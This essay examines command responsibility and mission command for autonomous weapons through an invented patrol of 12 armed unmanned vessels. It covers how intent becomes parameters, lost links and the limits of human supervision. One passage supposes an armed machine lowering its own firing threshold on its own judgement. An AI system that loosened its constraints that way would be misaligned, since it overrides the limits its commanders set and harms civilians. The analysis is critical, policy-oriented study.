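# Command Responsibility for Autonomous Military Systems under Mission Command

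## What are mission command and command responsibility?

Mission command is a way of running a military force in which a senior officer tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. Command responsibility is a doctrine of criminal law under which a commander may be liable for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. Soldiers often use the term more loosely, for the rule that a commander answers for everything the unit does. A force that delegates widely must apply both ideas, so an officer who leaves the method to subordinates still answers for some of what they do. Combining the two is hard with human subordinates and harder with a machine that picks its own targets.

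### Prussian origins

The German name for mission command is *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau looked for a way to command large armies spread over long distances. According to the U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019), their debate centred on the realisation that an officer in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did.

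Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, trusted no plan past the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he gave his commanders an objective and some general instructions and left the tactics to them. *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*, in Small Wars Journal, quotes a translation of his advice to commanders of large units to "order no more than is absolutely necessary", with shorter and more general orders at higher levels of authority. He favored this approach because junior officers had a better view of the situation, and because a senior who keeps intervening takes over other people's work, makes them do it worse, and ends up with more tasks than he can do. Prussia fought three wars with the method between 1864 and 1871, and the German drill regulations of 1888 codified it.

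American officers had similar habits before the Army adopted the term "mission command". In April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman describing the work he wanted done against the Confederate army in Georgia. He left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way" and asked only to see the plan. *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026) dates the term's first use in Army doctrine to 2003, ten years after the Army's operations manual defined the related idea of commander's intent.

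Poor communications explain much of this history. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, call the practice a legacy of a time when nobody could send explicit orders throughout a battle, and they doubt that history favours delegation in general. Neither the Macedonian phalanx nor the Roman maniple could have held together if its men had made independent decisions. If Hill and Niemi are right, the case for mission command weakens as radio links improve. It becomes stronger again whenever an enemy jams the links or a fleet switches them off to avoid detection, and navies now expect to fight under those conditions.

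### What the American services mean by it

The U.S. Army treats mission command as a form of command and control in which subordinates make and carry out decisions locally, as far as the situation warrants. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) quotes the joint definition, which applies across the services, from the armed forces' capstone publication: "the conduct of military operations through decentralized execution based upon mission-type orders". A mission-type order states the intended result but not how to achieve it.

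Such an order depends on the *commander's intent*, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that subordinates use to decide their own actions. Army commanders write it themselves, in a brief paragraph at most, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. The intent also sets the limits of a subordinate's freedom. Within those limits, the Army makes "disciplined initiative" a duty. A subordinate who cannot reach the commander must depart from orders that no longer fit the situation. One who is unsure whether to call for guidance or seize a passing opportunity should act, provided the action stays within the intent.

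The Navy had long practised something close to this under the name "command by negation", in which a subordinate acts unless a superior objects, but it formally adopted mission command only in April 2020, when it revised its core doctrine. Kikuchi (2024), in *Mission Command in Networked Forces*, explains that the revised doctrine contrasts mission command, or "command by influence", with two older styles, command by direction and command by planning. Officers who use the older styles try to eliminate uncertainty, while those who use command by influence try to need less certainty. The Navy now prefers command by influence because an enemy may break the network and ships that transmit give away their positions. In 2026 the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Caudle, insisted in remarks quoted by Janes that the fleet must prepare, practise and fight this way all the time, not only when networks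 fail.

### Detailed control

The opposite practice is *detailed control*, in which the senior prescribes the method and supervises each step. A lot of information flows up the chain of command, and explicit orders flow down. In *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1*, McGeehan, a US Navy officer, grants that this suits deliberate work with no margin for error, such as steering a bomb disposal robot. Detailed control fails when something interrupts the flow of information up or down the chain, but it can also fail when information flows too well. For example, McGeehan repeats the historian Martin van Creveld's description of a company commander in a firefight in Vietnam, with the battalion, brigade and division commanders circling above him in separate helicopters, each asking him to change frequency and explain the situation.

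Technology is only one reason officers drift towards detailed control. In January 1941 Admiral Ernest King, then commanding the US Atlantic Fleet, complained that his flag officers had made it almost standard practice to tell subordinates how to do a thing as well as what to do. One cause he gave was seniors' fear that a subordinate's mistake would count against them and cost them promotion. The more strictly a service holds commanders to account, the more reason they have to stop delegating, and autonomous systems make this problem worse than it was when the subordinates were trained officers.

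In practice, most commanders mix detailed and mission command. A 1996 Marine Corps publication cited by Hill and Niemi holds that no commander will rely purely on either. The U.S. Army likewise tells commanders to adjust their level of control to the situation, considering factors such as risk, the rules of engagement, the unit's training, and the degree of legal and ethical ambiguity. Kikuchi restates van Creveld's point that when a headquarters takes decisions away from its subordinates, it becomes more certain but leaves them less certain, and when it delegates, it has to accept more uncertainty itself.

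### Command, control and what an officer cannot delegate

Command and control are distinct, though military writers often pair the terms. *Command* is the authority to decide and direct, while *control* is the means of monitoring events and correcting them. In the Navy's older doctrine, as McGeehan quotes it, a commander likewise commands by deciding what must happen and leading people towards it, and controls by monitoring and influencing the action.

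A commander can lose control while retaining command authority. A captain whose radio goes dead keeps full legal authority over the ships at sea but can no longer learn what they are doing or stop them. The U.S. Army holds that effective command is impossible without control, but it counts as aids to control several things that a commander settles beforehand, including the intent, orders, standing procedures and boundaries on a map. By that account, the captain has lost the means of control that work during an operation but kept those fixed before it began. How effective the remaining control is depends on how well subordinates follow the captain's instructions and whether events stay within what the captain imagined when writing them.

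Commanders can delegate authority but not accountability, which is the duty to answer for what happens. Under Army doctrine, subordinates are accountable to their commander for how they use delegated authority, yet the commander remains "solely responsible and accountable" for their actions. These statements seem to conflict. The most likely reading is that each person answers to the commander directly above. A lieutenant answers to the captain, and the captain answers to the next commander up and cannot use the lieutenant as an excuse.

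### Remotely operated, supervised and autonomous systems

An *autonomous system* is a machine that, once activated, chooses among actions without further human input. The US Department of Defense policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". Selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. The definition applies regardless of the machine's sophistication, so it covers a crude device that finds a target and fires unaided but excludes software that studies a thousand radar tracks and recommends one to a human who makes the choice.

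The directive has a separate category, the *semi-autonomous* weapon, for systems that engage only targets an operator has already selected, such as a homing missile fired at a particular ship. An operator may select a group, but it must be a discrete one, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, rather than a type of vessel. A machine programmed to attack any missile boat of a certain model that enters an area is therefore selecting its own targets, even though a human described them.

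The arrangements between human and machine differ mainly in what the human does after launch:

- With a *remotely operated* system, a person who is somewhere else actively controls the platform. The MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, is McGeehan's example; it relies on a constant data link between aircraft and operator.
- With a *supervised* system, the machine selects and engages targets, and an operator watches and can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Department of Defense has in mind, among other uses, the defence of ships and bases against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. The Phalanx gun on American warships works this way: in its automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles, and a sailor can order it to hold fire.
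- With a fully *autonomous* system, nobody needs to watch. The X-47B, an experimental Navy aircraft, made the first launch and recovery of its kind from an aircraft carrier in 2013 with software flying it. It never chose a target, so it was an autonomous system without being an autonomous weapon.

The Department of Defense treats supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon because the machine still chooses the target, even though an operator can interrupt it. The operator can do so only while the communications link works, so a vessel built with an override is unsupervised once it stops receiving signals.

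Some critics want a stricter standard than the American one. Their standard, *meaningful human control*, would require a human to understand, foresee and be able to limit what a weapon does.

### Two meanings of "command responsibility"

Lawyers usually use "command responsibility" to mean the criminal doctrine. It applies when subordinates have committed crimes and a commander with *effective control*, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish those crimes, failed to do so. A court decides the case and can send a convicted commander to prison.

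Officers often use "command responsibility" to mean something much wider. The U.S. Army holds that the commander alone is responsible for what the command "does or fails to do", which covers a grounded ship or a failed inspection as well as a massacre. A service can remove the officer without a crime or a trial, through an administrative decision known as *relief for cause*, often citing "loss of confidence". The U.S. Navy states the rule especially strictly, describing the responsibility as absolute.

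From here on, *command responsibility* means only the criminal doctrine, and *command accountability* means the rule inside an armed service that a commanding officer answers for everything the unit does. Confusing the two leads to mistakes. Someone may show that no court could convict a commander for a machine's error and wrongly conclude that nobody would answer for it, even if the error ended the commander's career. Or someone may cite the strictness of naval tradition as if it settled a question of criminal guilt.

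Neither term covers moral blame. Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when a machine causes harm and no human meets the usual conditions for blame. Such a gap can exist even when a military service has identified an officer to punish.

### Twelve vessels on patrol

In this invented case, a navy captain at a headquarters ashore commands 12 armed unmanned surface vessels, each able to select and engage targets by itself. Their task is a 30-day patrol to stop hostile missile boats from passing through a stretch of sea. The captain writes the intent, sets the boundaries of the patrol area and the conditions for opening fire, and sends the vessels out. They keep radio silence to avoid revealing where they are, so the captain receives no reports and sends no corrections. During the patrol, one vessel misidentifies a fishing boat as a missile boat and fires on it, which the captain learns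 afterwards.

The Department of Defense would call the hit on the fishing boat an "unintended engagement", meaning a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The captain knew in general that recognition software makes mistakes, but had no way to know that this vessel would make this one, or to call it off. The case leaves open three facts that may change the verdict: who ordered the silence, how thoroughly anyone had tested the software against local fishing boats, and whether the captain could have declined the task.

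If a lieutenant aboard a crewed patrol boat had made the same error during the same communications silence, the lieutenant would answer to the captain for the decision to fire, and the captain would answer to the admiral for trusting the lieutenant. With the unmanned vessel, the captain is the lowest person in the chain of command. A navy can inspect, reprogram or scrap a machine, but it cannot hold it accountable for using its authority badly.

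The captain's position is awkward because commanders usually deserve to be held accountable on the grounds that they could have trained their units better, checked on them, or stopped them in time. The U.S. Army goes directly from saying that commanders are solely accountable to requiring them to check on subordinates and give them direction. Under mission command, commanders give up some of that control, and a captain who sends machines on a silent patrol gives up nearly all that remains after launch while staying just as accountable.

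## Can a machine be given intent instead of instructions?

A captain who sends out 12 vessels without communications can influence them only through what the navy put aboard before they sailed. If that includes the captain's intent, the patrol is mission command in roughly the usual sense, but if it includes only instructions, the captain has exercised detailed control in advance.

McGeehan argues that autonomous systems need mission command, because detailed control defeats much of the purpose of having them. He suggests that the commander's guidance could become "a series of rules and parameters" uploaded to the vehicle, which would then set out and solve problems along the way. But he acknowledges that where the instructions run out, the vehicle has only its algorithms, which may not handle a new or ambiguous situation as a person would. He compares this to the 2010 stock market "flash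 crash", when trading programs following prearranged criteria misread the situation and briefly erased $1 trillion in value.

But rules and parameters are instructions. Uploading them all at once, instead of sending them one by one over a radio, changes little except the timing of detailed control. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* similarly argues that, in human forces, mission command is an empty concept if superiors delegate only execution, since even the Russian approach decentralises execution. For McGeehan's proposal to count as mission command, the machine would have to use the purpose of a task to work out actions that nobody listed.

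### The seven principles applied to a machine

In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, Bunker (2020) asked how far machines could work within the seven principles in the U.S. Army's mission command manual. He holds that the Army meant the doctrine only for humans commanding humans, who feel fear and camaraderie and understand honour and self-sacrifice. According to Viher (2020), a Croatian officer who reviewed the paper, Bunker argues that competence and risk acceptance carry over to machines because software can compute them, but trust does not because it is emotional and grows out of shared experience. He thinks the other four principles carry over only in part, and less so as the battlefield gets more complex.

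Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) revised those verdicts upwards in *Meaningful Human Command*. They want to replace meaningful human control with a standard under which a human sets the intent and the limits, and the machine acts freely within them.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
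| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, "functionally bounded" |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

A person gains *competence* through schooling, assignments and repeated training, and commanders keep assessing it to decide how much to delegate. A machine instead has a test record, which may be better than any lieutenant's but covers only the test conditions and one version of the software. In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a monograph from the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, Michael (2020) points out that software updates make the commander dependent on a third party, whoever writes them. Twelve vessels running the same software also share its blind spots, whereas 12 lieutenants would seldom all mistake the same kind of fishing boat for a missile boat.

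Michael cares most about the principle of *mutual trust*. He calls it the "golden thread", and by his count the Army describes five of the seven principles in terms of it. The research he draws on divides trust in a known person into stages. People first see consistent behaviour, then form a view of the person's motives, and finally make a leap of faith. A commander can see consistency in a machine, and experience seems to help. Michael cites a survey in which the soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground rated drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, though those who had worked more with drones were more likely to prefer them. The second stage is harder because a machine has no motives to examine beyond the objectives its designers gave it.

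The trust also runs only one way, from commander to vessel. The U.S. Army wants subordinates to believe that their commander will back them, because they then act more boldly. A vessel does not need that reassurance, but it also lacks a lieutenant's wish to keep the captain's good opinion, which gives the lieutenant a reason to be careful. Hepworth and colleagues think one-way trust may be enough for some tasks, provided the machine is reliable and human oversight continues, but oversight does not continue during a silent patrol.

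*Shared understanding* between people rests on common doctrine, common professional language and a lot of conversation, including subordinates telling seniors that they are wrong. It fades when people stop talking. For a machine, Hepworth and colleagues substitute a working model of the mission, its objectives and its constraints. They concede that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, mostly with questionnaires, while the machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". This is a weak basis for changing Bunker's answer from "partly" to "yes".

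Commander's intent and mission orders both depend on the commander being able to leave things out. The U.S. Army tells commanders not to repeat what standing procedures cover or what the force commonly understands. An order to a lieutenant can be short because years of training have taught the lieutenant what the order leaves out. When the recipient is a machine, someone has to supply that knowledge deliberately, and that person may be an engineer who has never met the commander.

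Bunker agrees with Hepworth and colleagues that *risk acceptance* suits machines, since software is good at estimating probabilities. But accepting a risk is a separate step from estimating it. The vessel can compute a 2% chance that its target is a fishing boat, but a human has to decide whether that is low enough. Michael adds that unmanned weapons change which risks matter. With no crew to lose, the commander worries less about danger to their own force and is left weighing escalation and harm to civilians, the risks a service is least likely to forgive.

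Michael concludes that the seven principles already offer a sound framework for autonomous weapons. He imagined two futures, one with few limits on such weapons and one with firmer policies, and applied the principles to each. What he calls mutual trust is mostly the commander's confidence in a tested product. Bunker's view, that the doctrine needs rethinking before it can cover machines, fits the comparison better, although his stress on missing emotions seems misplaced, since a vessel that feels no fear or hatred might be better for it. More seriously, machines lack the background knowledge that lets an order be short, and they cannot answer for a choice, as the lieutenant's case will show.

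AUSA, the association that published Bunker's paper, reports that he wants "a full-on review" of how machines would operate under the doctrine. His research agenda includes new command models for mixed human and machine forces, ways to make behaviour in mixed units predictable, and exercises and war games to test the results. The U.S. Army's Mission Command Center of Excellence, the obvious home for such a review, has since closed. It ended 16 years of work on doctrine and leader development on 30 June 2026, and its staff and functions are moving to Combined Arms Command, according to the Army's *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence* (2026).

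### Turning the patrol order into parameters

Suppose the captain of the 12 vessels writes this order, as if for a human subordinate:

> Enemy missile boats are coming through the strait to attack our convoys. From 1 June, patrol between the northern and southern lines for 30 days and stop them getting through. I want the convoy route kept open until the last convoy has passed, without harm to neutral shipping and with the fishing fleet still able to work. Fire only on boats you have identified as enemy missile boats. Keep radio silence.

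A lieutenant could sail on that. For a conventionally programmed vessel, someone has to convert it into settings, perhaps like these:

| In the order | Setting on the vessel | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two lines | A polygon of coordinates, with weapons locked outside it | Very little |
| 30 days, until the last convoy has passed | Weapons live from 1 to 30 June | The reason for the date: if the last convoy passes on day 20, nothing remains to protect |
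| Enemy missile boats | Two target classes, matched on radar return, infrared image and speed | "Enemy": a neutral navy may own the same model, and an enemy crew may be surrendering |
| Identified | A classifier score of at least 0.98 on two sensors for 20 seconds | Doubt about objects unlike anything in the training images |
| Stop them getting through | Engage any contact in a target class that is heading south | Milder ways to succeed, such as making the boat turn back |
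| Neutral shipping and the fishing fleet | No firing within 500 metres of a contact classed as civilian | Harm by other means, such as frightening the fleet into port |
| Nothing: the captain left it unsaid | Abort and return if the sensors disagree, the position error exceeds 200 metres or a recall signal arrives | Every reason to stop that nobody thought to list |

The settings preserve the area, the dates and anything else a sensor can measure almost exactly, but they lose the purpose. "Enemy" refers to a boat's allegiance, and the settings replace it with the boat's shape and speed. Suppose a missile boat picks up the crew of a sunken fishing boat and carries them south to the nearest port. The missile boat meets every condition for firing, and no civilian vessel remains afloat to trigger the 500-metre rule. A lieutenant with binoculars would see fishermen on the deck and reconsider firing.

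Choosing the threshold also means deciding how to balance the risk of attacking fishing boats against the risk of missing missile boats. In an invented example, the vessels examine 2,000 fishing boats and 10 missile boats during the month, and the software accepts as targets 95% of the missile boats and one fishing boat in 1,000. The captain should then expect 9.5 correct engagements and two wrong ones, so about one engagement in six would hit a fishing boat. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong engagement is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 86%. A stricter setting that accepts one fishing boat in 10,000 cuts that chance to 18%, but if it also lowers detection to 70%, an average of three missile boats would get past instead of 0.5.

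The captain's order does not specify how to weigh protecting convoys against endangering fishing crews. A lieutenant would judge this case by case, but the vessel needs the tradeoff set in advance. If the captain does not decide it, whoever sets the vessel's threshold does. The U.S. Army distinguishes accepting a risk from gambling, which it defines as risking the force without reasonable information about the outcome. By analogy, a captain who has not seen error rates for local fishing boats is gambling with other people's lives rather than accepting a risk.

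Michael describes the design choice in terms of tethers. A short-tethered weapon works beside a human, who supplies the guidance that is hard to program. A long-tethered weapon needs software that contains the orders, the intent, the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, and logic for judging whether an attack is legal. He would rather have a human acknowledge an order, in words or body language, than rely on a "blinking green light". He adds that long tethers suit places with few civilians. His example is an American unmanned vessel intended to hunt submarines for months at a time, which is unlikely to meet a civilian submarine. The 12 vessels have equally long tethers but operate in a strait full of fishing boats.

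### Orders in ordinary language

Since 2025, engineers have shown that a machine can take a version of the order itself. *Maritime Mission Planning for Unmanned Surface Vessel using Large Language Model* (Ud Din, Akram and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations in which models such as GPT-4 turned high-level instructions into plans for an unmanned vessel and revised them as its controllers reported back. In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, Cladera and colleagues (2025) expect users to want to specify missions "at the level of intent". Their drone and ground robot carried out seven missions given in plain language, ranging up to a kilometre, sharing maps whenever they had a link, and adapting to changes to the mission on the way. For larger aircraft, Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, report that their system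 succeeded on more than 97% of medium- and long-range missions across 2,000 pairs of American airports and took under three seconds to turn an instruction into a flight path.

These results make part of Bunker's case out of date, because it relied on the observation that computers had beaten people only in tightly defined domains such as chess, go and poker. A language model supplies much of the background that a mission order leaves out. Told that the patrol exists to protect convoys, it could plausibly infer that the job ends when the last one has passed, or that a missile boat which turns back counts as a success. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026) proposes a framework that includes a language model and adds a step that no list of settings includes. The framework aims to determine whether an underwater vehicle is capable of the mission before planning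 it.

Intent is still translated into parameters, but the model now does the translating. In *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns the inspection of ships' hulls, the language model interprets the operator's goals and produces "structured plans or parameters" for the rest of the system. Other designs add layers. *Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander* (2025) treats the model as a "central commander" of several ground vehicles rather than an interpreter of someone else's orders. If the captain's patrol worked that way, a lead vessel could divide the strait among the other 11, and machines would interpret the captain's intent twice before it reached a gun.

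Parameters are rigid, but the captain can read them before launch and know what the vessel will treat as a target. A paragraph of intent lets the vessel use good sense in cases nobody foresaw, but for the same reason nobody can list in advance what it will do. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge this and do not try to predict a machine's actions. They aim instead to shape its constraints and preferences so that it decides under much the same influences as the commander. They also have the machine give a "back brief", repeating the mission, route and limits to the commander before it leaves. That would catch a misreading of the order, but would reveal much less about how the vessel will treat a strange contact in the third week. The 97% figure gives little reassurance here either, because anyone can check whether an aircraft reached the right airport, while the captain's order depends on whether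 a particular boat was a proper target.

### Does the machine show initiative?

Hepworth and colleagues use a story to argue for machine *initiative*. An unmanned ground vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander picks one of three routes, prioritizes concealment over speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, adding 2–3% to the journey, and it carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to arrive, and takes the detour at once. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves.

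Hepworth and colleagues regard this as disciplined initiative, since nobody had programmed the vehicle for that particular obstacle and it derived its response from the intent. The vehicle did some of what the Army asks of a subordinate whose orders no longer fit, because it found its own way round instead of just following a list. But the 5% limit only required a report and did not forbid the detour, and the vehicle relaxed its constraints under a built-in failsafe mode, so it was following one rule about when to set aside another.

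A lieutenant can go further and decide that the order rests on a mistake, for instance because the hospital has moved. Planners built on language models may learn to do this reliably, and their recent progress makes it rash to rule that out. The story can't show whether they will, or how often such a vehicle would relax the wrong constraint, because both the detour and the happy ending are invented.

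On an armed vessel, the same ability is alarming. A machine that may stretch a travel limit to save a life could, by the same reasoning, lower its confidence threshold for firing to save a convoy. Few captains would permit that. Most would probably fix the limits on firing and allow latitude only in navigation and search. The Army's field regulations of 1941 prescribed harsher censure for inaction than for errors of judgement, and current doctrine keeps that preference for action. A designer of autonomous weapons would want the opposite default, with the machine holding fire when in doubt. The vessel would then have plenty of initiative in how it moves but almost none in firing, which is the decision the captain is most likely to have to answer for.

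### Why a lieutenant can share the blame

Subordinates who lose contact with their commander may act "on their own responsibility", in the U.S. Army's phrase. If a lieutenant does so, the captain in command remains accountable, but the lieutenant becomes accountable too.

An officer who obeys an order can cite it as a reason. A lieutenant who departs from it gives up that protection, acts on his or her own judgement and so can share the blame with the captain. The lieutenant knew the order's purpose, could have chosen otherwise, can explain the choice afterwards and has a career to lose. An autonomous vessel's log may show which sensor readings led to the shot, and a language model may even produce a readable account of its reasons. But the vessel never had the protection of obedience to give up, and the navy has nothing to take away from it. If it departs from the order, nobody below the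 captain can share the blame. The designers and testers may deserve some, but they are outside the captain's chain of command.

Hepworth and colleagues deny that this leaves an accountability gap. They argue that a chain of human responsibility always exists because people decided to build, approve and deploy the machine, and they would hold the military unit as a whole accountable. Such a chain does exist, but in most services a unit answers through its commanding officer, so the captain would still be accountable under their proposal. They also suggest giving robots the equivalent of a rank to show what each is fit to do. Demoting a vessel would warn other captains not to rely on it, but it would not reduce the first captain's accountability.

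The Army softens accountability for human subordinates in one respect, by expecting commanders to underwrite good-faith mistakes so that people learn to use their judgement. It ties this to training before a unit goes into combat. A machine cannot act in good faith, so the nearest equivalent would be an admiral who underwrites the captain's good-faith decision to launch.

### Where the decision to fire should sit

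So far the captain has assumed that the vessels should decide when to fire. Hill and Niemi think officers trained in mission command ask how to delegate well without first asking whether to delegate, although delegation is only one way to exercise control and is sometimes the wrong one. Hill and Niemi distinguish situational awareness, knowing what is happening, from situational understanding, knowing why and what to do about it. Sensors are making awareness easier to achieve, but understanding remains rare at every rank. Under their alternative, "flexive command", a decision goes to whoever can make the best choice in time for it to matter. To find that person, a commander asks how fast the decisions come and whether anyone can slow them down, how complex the problem is, how difficult communication is, and what failure would mean strategically and politically.

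For the patrol, those answers conflict. The risk of communicating favours leaving the decision to the vessel, but the consequences of sinking a neutral fishing boat favour leaving it to a senior human. Speed matters less, since a boat doing 40 knots needs about 16 minutes to cover 20 kilometres. That is long enough for an officer to look at a picture, if the vessel may break silence to send one. The captain could let the vessels patrol, search and track by themselves and have a human decide whether to fire. Viher describes an arrangement of this kind, in which the machine takes over the long and tiring work. It would meet much of McGeehan's objection to detailed control, as each vessel would still work alone for nearly the whole month. However, a vessel would give away its position whenever it asked for a decision.

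Hill and Niemi also expect automation to push control up the hierarchy, because groups of machines will coordinate faster than any officer on the spot can usefully intervene. Early musketry similarly left junior leaders little room to improvise because it depended on massed fire. If Hill and Niemi are right, "mission command" is a misleading name for the patrol, since the human decisions would have moved up to the captain who drew the boundaries, the staff who approved the threshold and the admiral who may have ordered the silence.

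Hill and Niemi's argument has a weakness in this case, because senior people can use their better understanding only if information reaches them. Writing in 2017, Hill and Niemi expected technology to keep delivering more of it. On a silent patrol, the captain has the understanding but not the vessel's awareness, because there is no link between the two while the vessels are at sea.

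## How does a commander lose control while still in command?

For about a century, each new means of communication gave senior officers more control over distant subordinates. Rear Admiral Caspar Goodrich served with the US Asiatic Squadron when the telegraph arrived. He recalled that an officer there was somebody before the undersea cable, but afterwards was "a damned errand boy at the end of a telegraph wire". McGeehan, who repeats the remark, also cites two newspaper articles from 1908 whose writers expected wireless to have the same effect in the Royal Navy. One admired the prospect of the First Sea Lord directing the fleet from London, while the other reported that officers feared "armchair control".

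Equipment was only one cause. In his 1941 order against excessive detail, Admiral King also blamed staffs that took over the work of lower commanders, and a habit among both seniors and juniors of expecting detailed instructions. He thought the custom of the service had almost become the opposite of initiative (King, 1941, *Admiral E.J. King's Philosophy of Command*). He warned that war would leave no time for such methods, and that officers who had never practised deciding for themselves would be unready for it. He issued a second order on the subject that April, according to War Room's *Shaving with a Blowtorch*.

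Computer networks strengthened the old tendency to direct units in detail. Simonetti and Tripodi warn that a commander who can reach almost every unit may stop acting like a coach and start acting like a chess player who moves each piece. Such control requires seeing the units, but navies want autonomous vessels partly because the vessels can keep working when nobody can see or reach them. Jamming, which drowns radio signals in noise, therefore gives a navy more reason to use autonomy while leaving the commander with less control.

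### Broken and silent links

Jamming can stop both reports and orders, whereas a vessel under radio silence sends no reports but can still receive orders. For example, the captain of the 12 vessels could broadcast a recall after a ceasefire, because the vessels' settings provide for one. But if a vessel targeted the fishing boat, the captain would receive no report of it and so would have no reason to send the recall in time.

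Links also fail without enemy interference. Reuters reported in April 2026 that a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, had cut off two dozen unmanned boats during a US Navy test in August 2025, leaving them floating off the California coast for almost an hour. In tests in April 2025, Starlink had struggled to carry the data needed to control several boats and flying drones at once, though a Navy safety report also faulted radios and network equipment from other suppliers. A link that copes with two vessels may fail with 12, and vessels have the most data to send at busy moments, when the captain most needs the link.

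Sometimes a third party controls the link. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments, affected Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, relays a report that after three days every mission using the service had failed.

What a machine does after losing contact depends on a choice somebody made earlier. The boats off California stopped, which was safe but useless. Some of the drones Russia sends against Kyiv keep attacking. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, explained that under the standard program a jammed drone goes on searching for a target while it has fuel, and under another it strikes anywhere (Skuratov, 2026, *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей на базі*, summarizing Financial Times reporting). He says in *Russian drones knocked off target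 over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) that jamming cannot shoot these drones down or redirect them. It can spoil their aim, but the explosive still lands somewhere.

Losing contact with subordinates is an old problem, and General Yamashita's lawyers emphasized it at his war crimes trial in 1945. Troops out of contact can still reconsider what they are doing, but an autonomous vessel follows its lost-link setting, so that setting is one of the most important orders the captain gives.

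Engineers can also extend links. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes long-range Russian drones that carry cameras and form mesh networks, where each drone relays signals for the others. Operators can then watch the drones approach a target deep inside Ukraine. The captain's vessels could relay messages in the same way, but each transmission would break their silence.

### Decisions faster than review

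Even over a perfect link, a supervisor can stop a shot only if there is enough time to receive the picture, understand it and send back an order before the weapon hits.

WhoWhatWhy watched The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian weapons company, test a drone that flies the last part of an attack by itself. An operator locked onto a parked car, the drone dived at it, and the operator took back control just before impact. One test run called for a dive from 200 metres, which would take eight seconds at an assumed 25 metres a second. The operator took back control in time because he had chosen the car and was already watching it. A supervisor who first had to work out what was on the screen would probably have been too late.

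On the captain's patrol, a supervisor would have minutes instead of seconds. Speed may still reduce human control there by increasing the number of decisions each officer handles. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data to find targets. With Maven, 20 people in one Army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the American war against Iran, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Humans still made the decisions, but each one could easily get less attention.

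Some writers expect this to end in "hyperwar", with exchanges so fast that human decisions almost disappear. Simonetti and Tripodi take the possibility seriously but think that deciding, unlike observing or acting, will still need a human who can intervene.

### One supervisor and 12 vessels

Suppose the vessels do have a link, and one officer ashore reviews their decisions. The officer's load is:

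load = vessels × decisions per minute by each vessel × minutes per review

During a busy period, each of the 12 vessels might make a decision worth reviewing every four minutes, or 0.25 a minute. If a review takes one minute, the load is 12 × 0.25 × 1 = 3 minutes of work every minute. The officer can then review at most a third of the decisions, or a sixth if the link works only half the time.

| Arrangement | Load per supervisor | Most that humans can review |
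|---|---|---|
| 12 vessels, one supervisor, constant link | 3 | One third |
| 12 vessels, one supervisor, link up half the time | 3 | One sixth |
| 12 vessels, three supervisors, link up half the time | 1 | One half |
| 12 vessels, one supervisor, 20-second reviews, constant link | 1 | All, in theory |
| Three vessels, one supervisor, constant link | 0.75 | All, after a wait |

The half-time figures assume that decisions can't wait for the link to return. If they can't, adding staff won't raise the share above one half. Shorter reviews improve the figures, but an officer who gives each contact 20 seconds may be doing little more than pressing a button.

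Even a load just below 1 can cause long waits, because decisions arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and each review takes a fixed time, the average wait is load × review time ÷ (2 × (1 − load)). That is a minute and a half at a load of 0.75 and four and a half minutes at 0.9. At a load of 1, the queue grows without limit. One officer could therefore supervise about three vessels at this pace, and a fleet of 12 would need about four officers.

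However, this arithmetic makes supervision look harder than it needs to be. At 0.25 decisions a minute each, the 12 vessels would make 129,600 decisions in 30 days, but nobody needs to review most of them. In the earlier example, the patrol met 2,010 boats and proposed to fire on 11 or 12. One officer could easily examine every proposed shot, unless the missile boats all came on the same night. But that officer would depend on the software to pick out the right cases, and would never see a missile boat that it had classed as a trawler. For this patrol, the silence is a bigger obstacle to human control than the number of vessels.

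### Behaviour that tests do not predict

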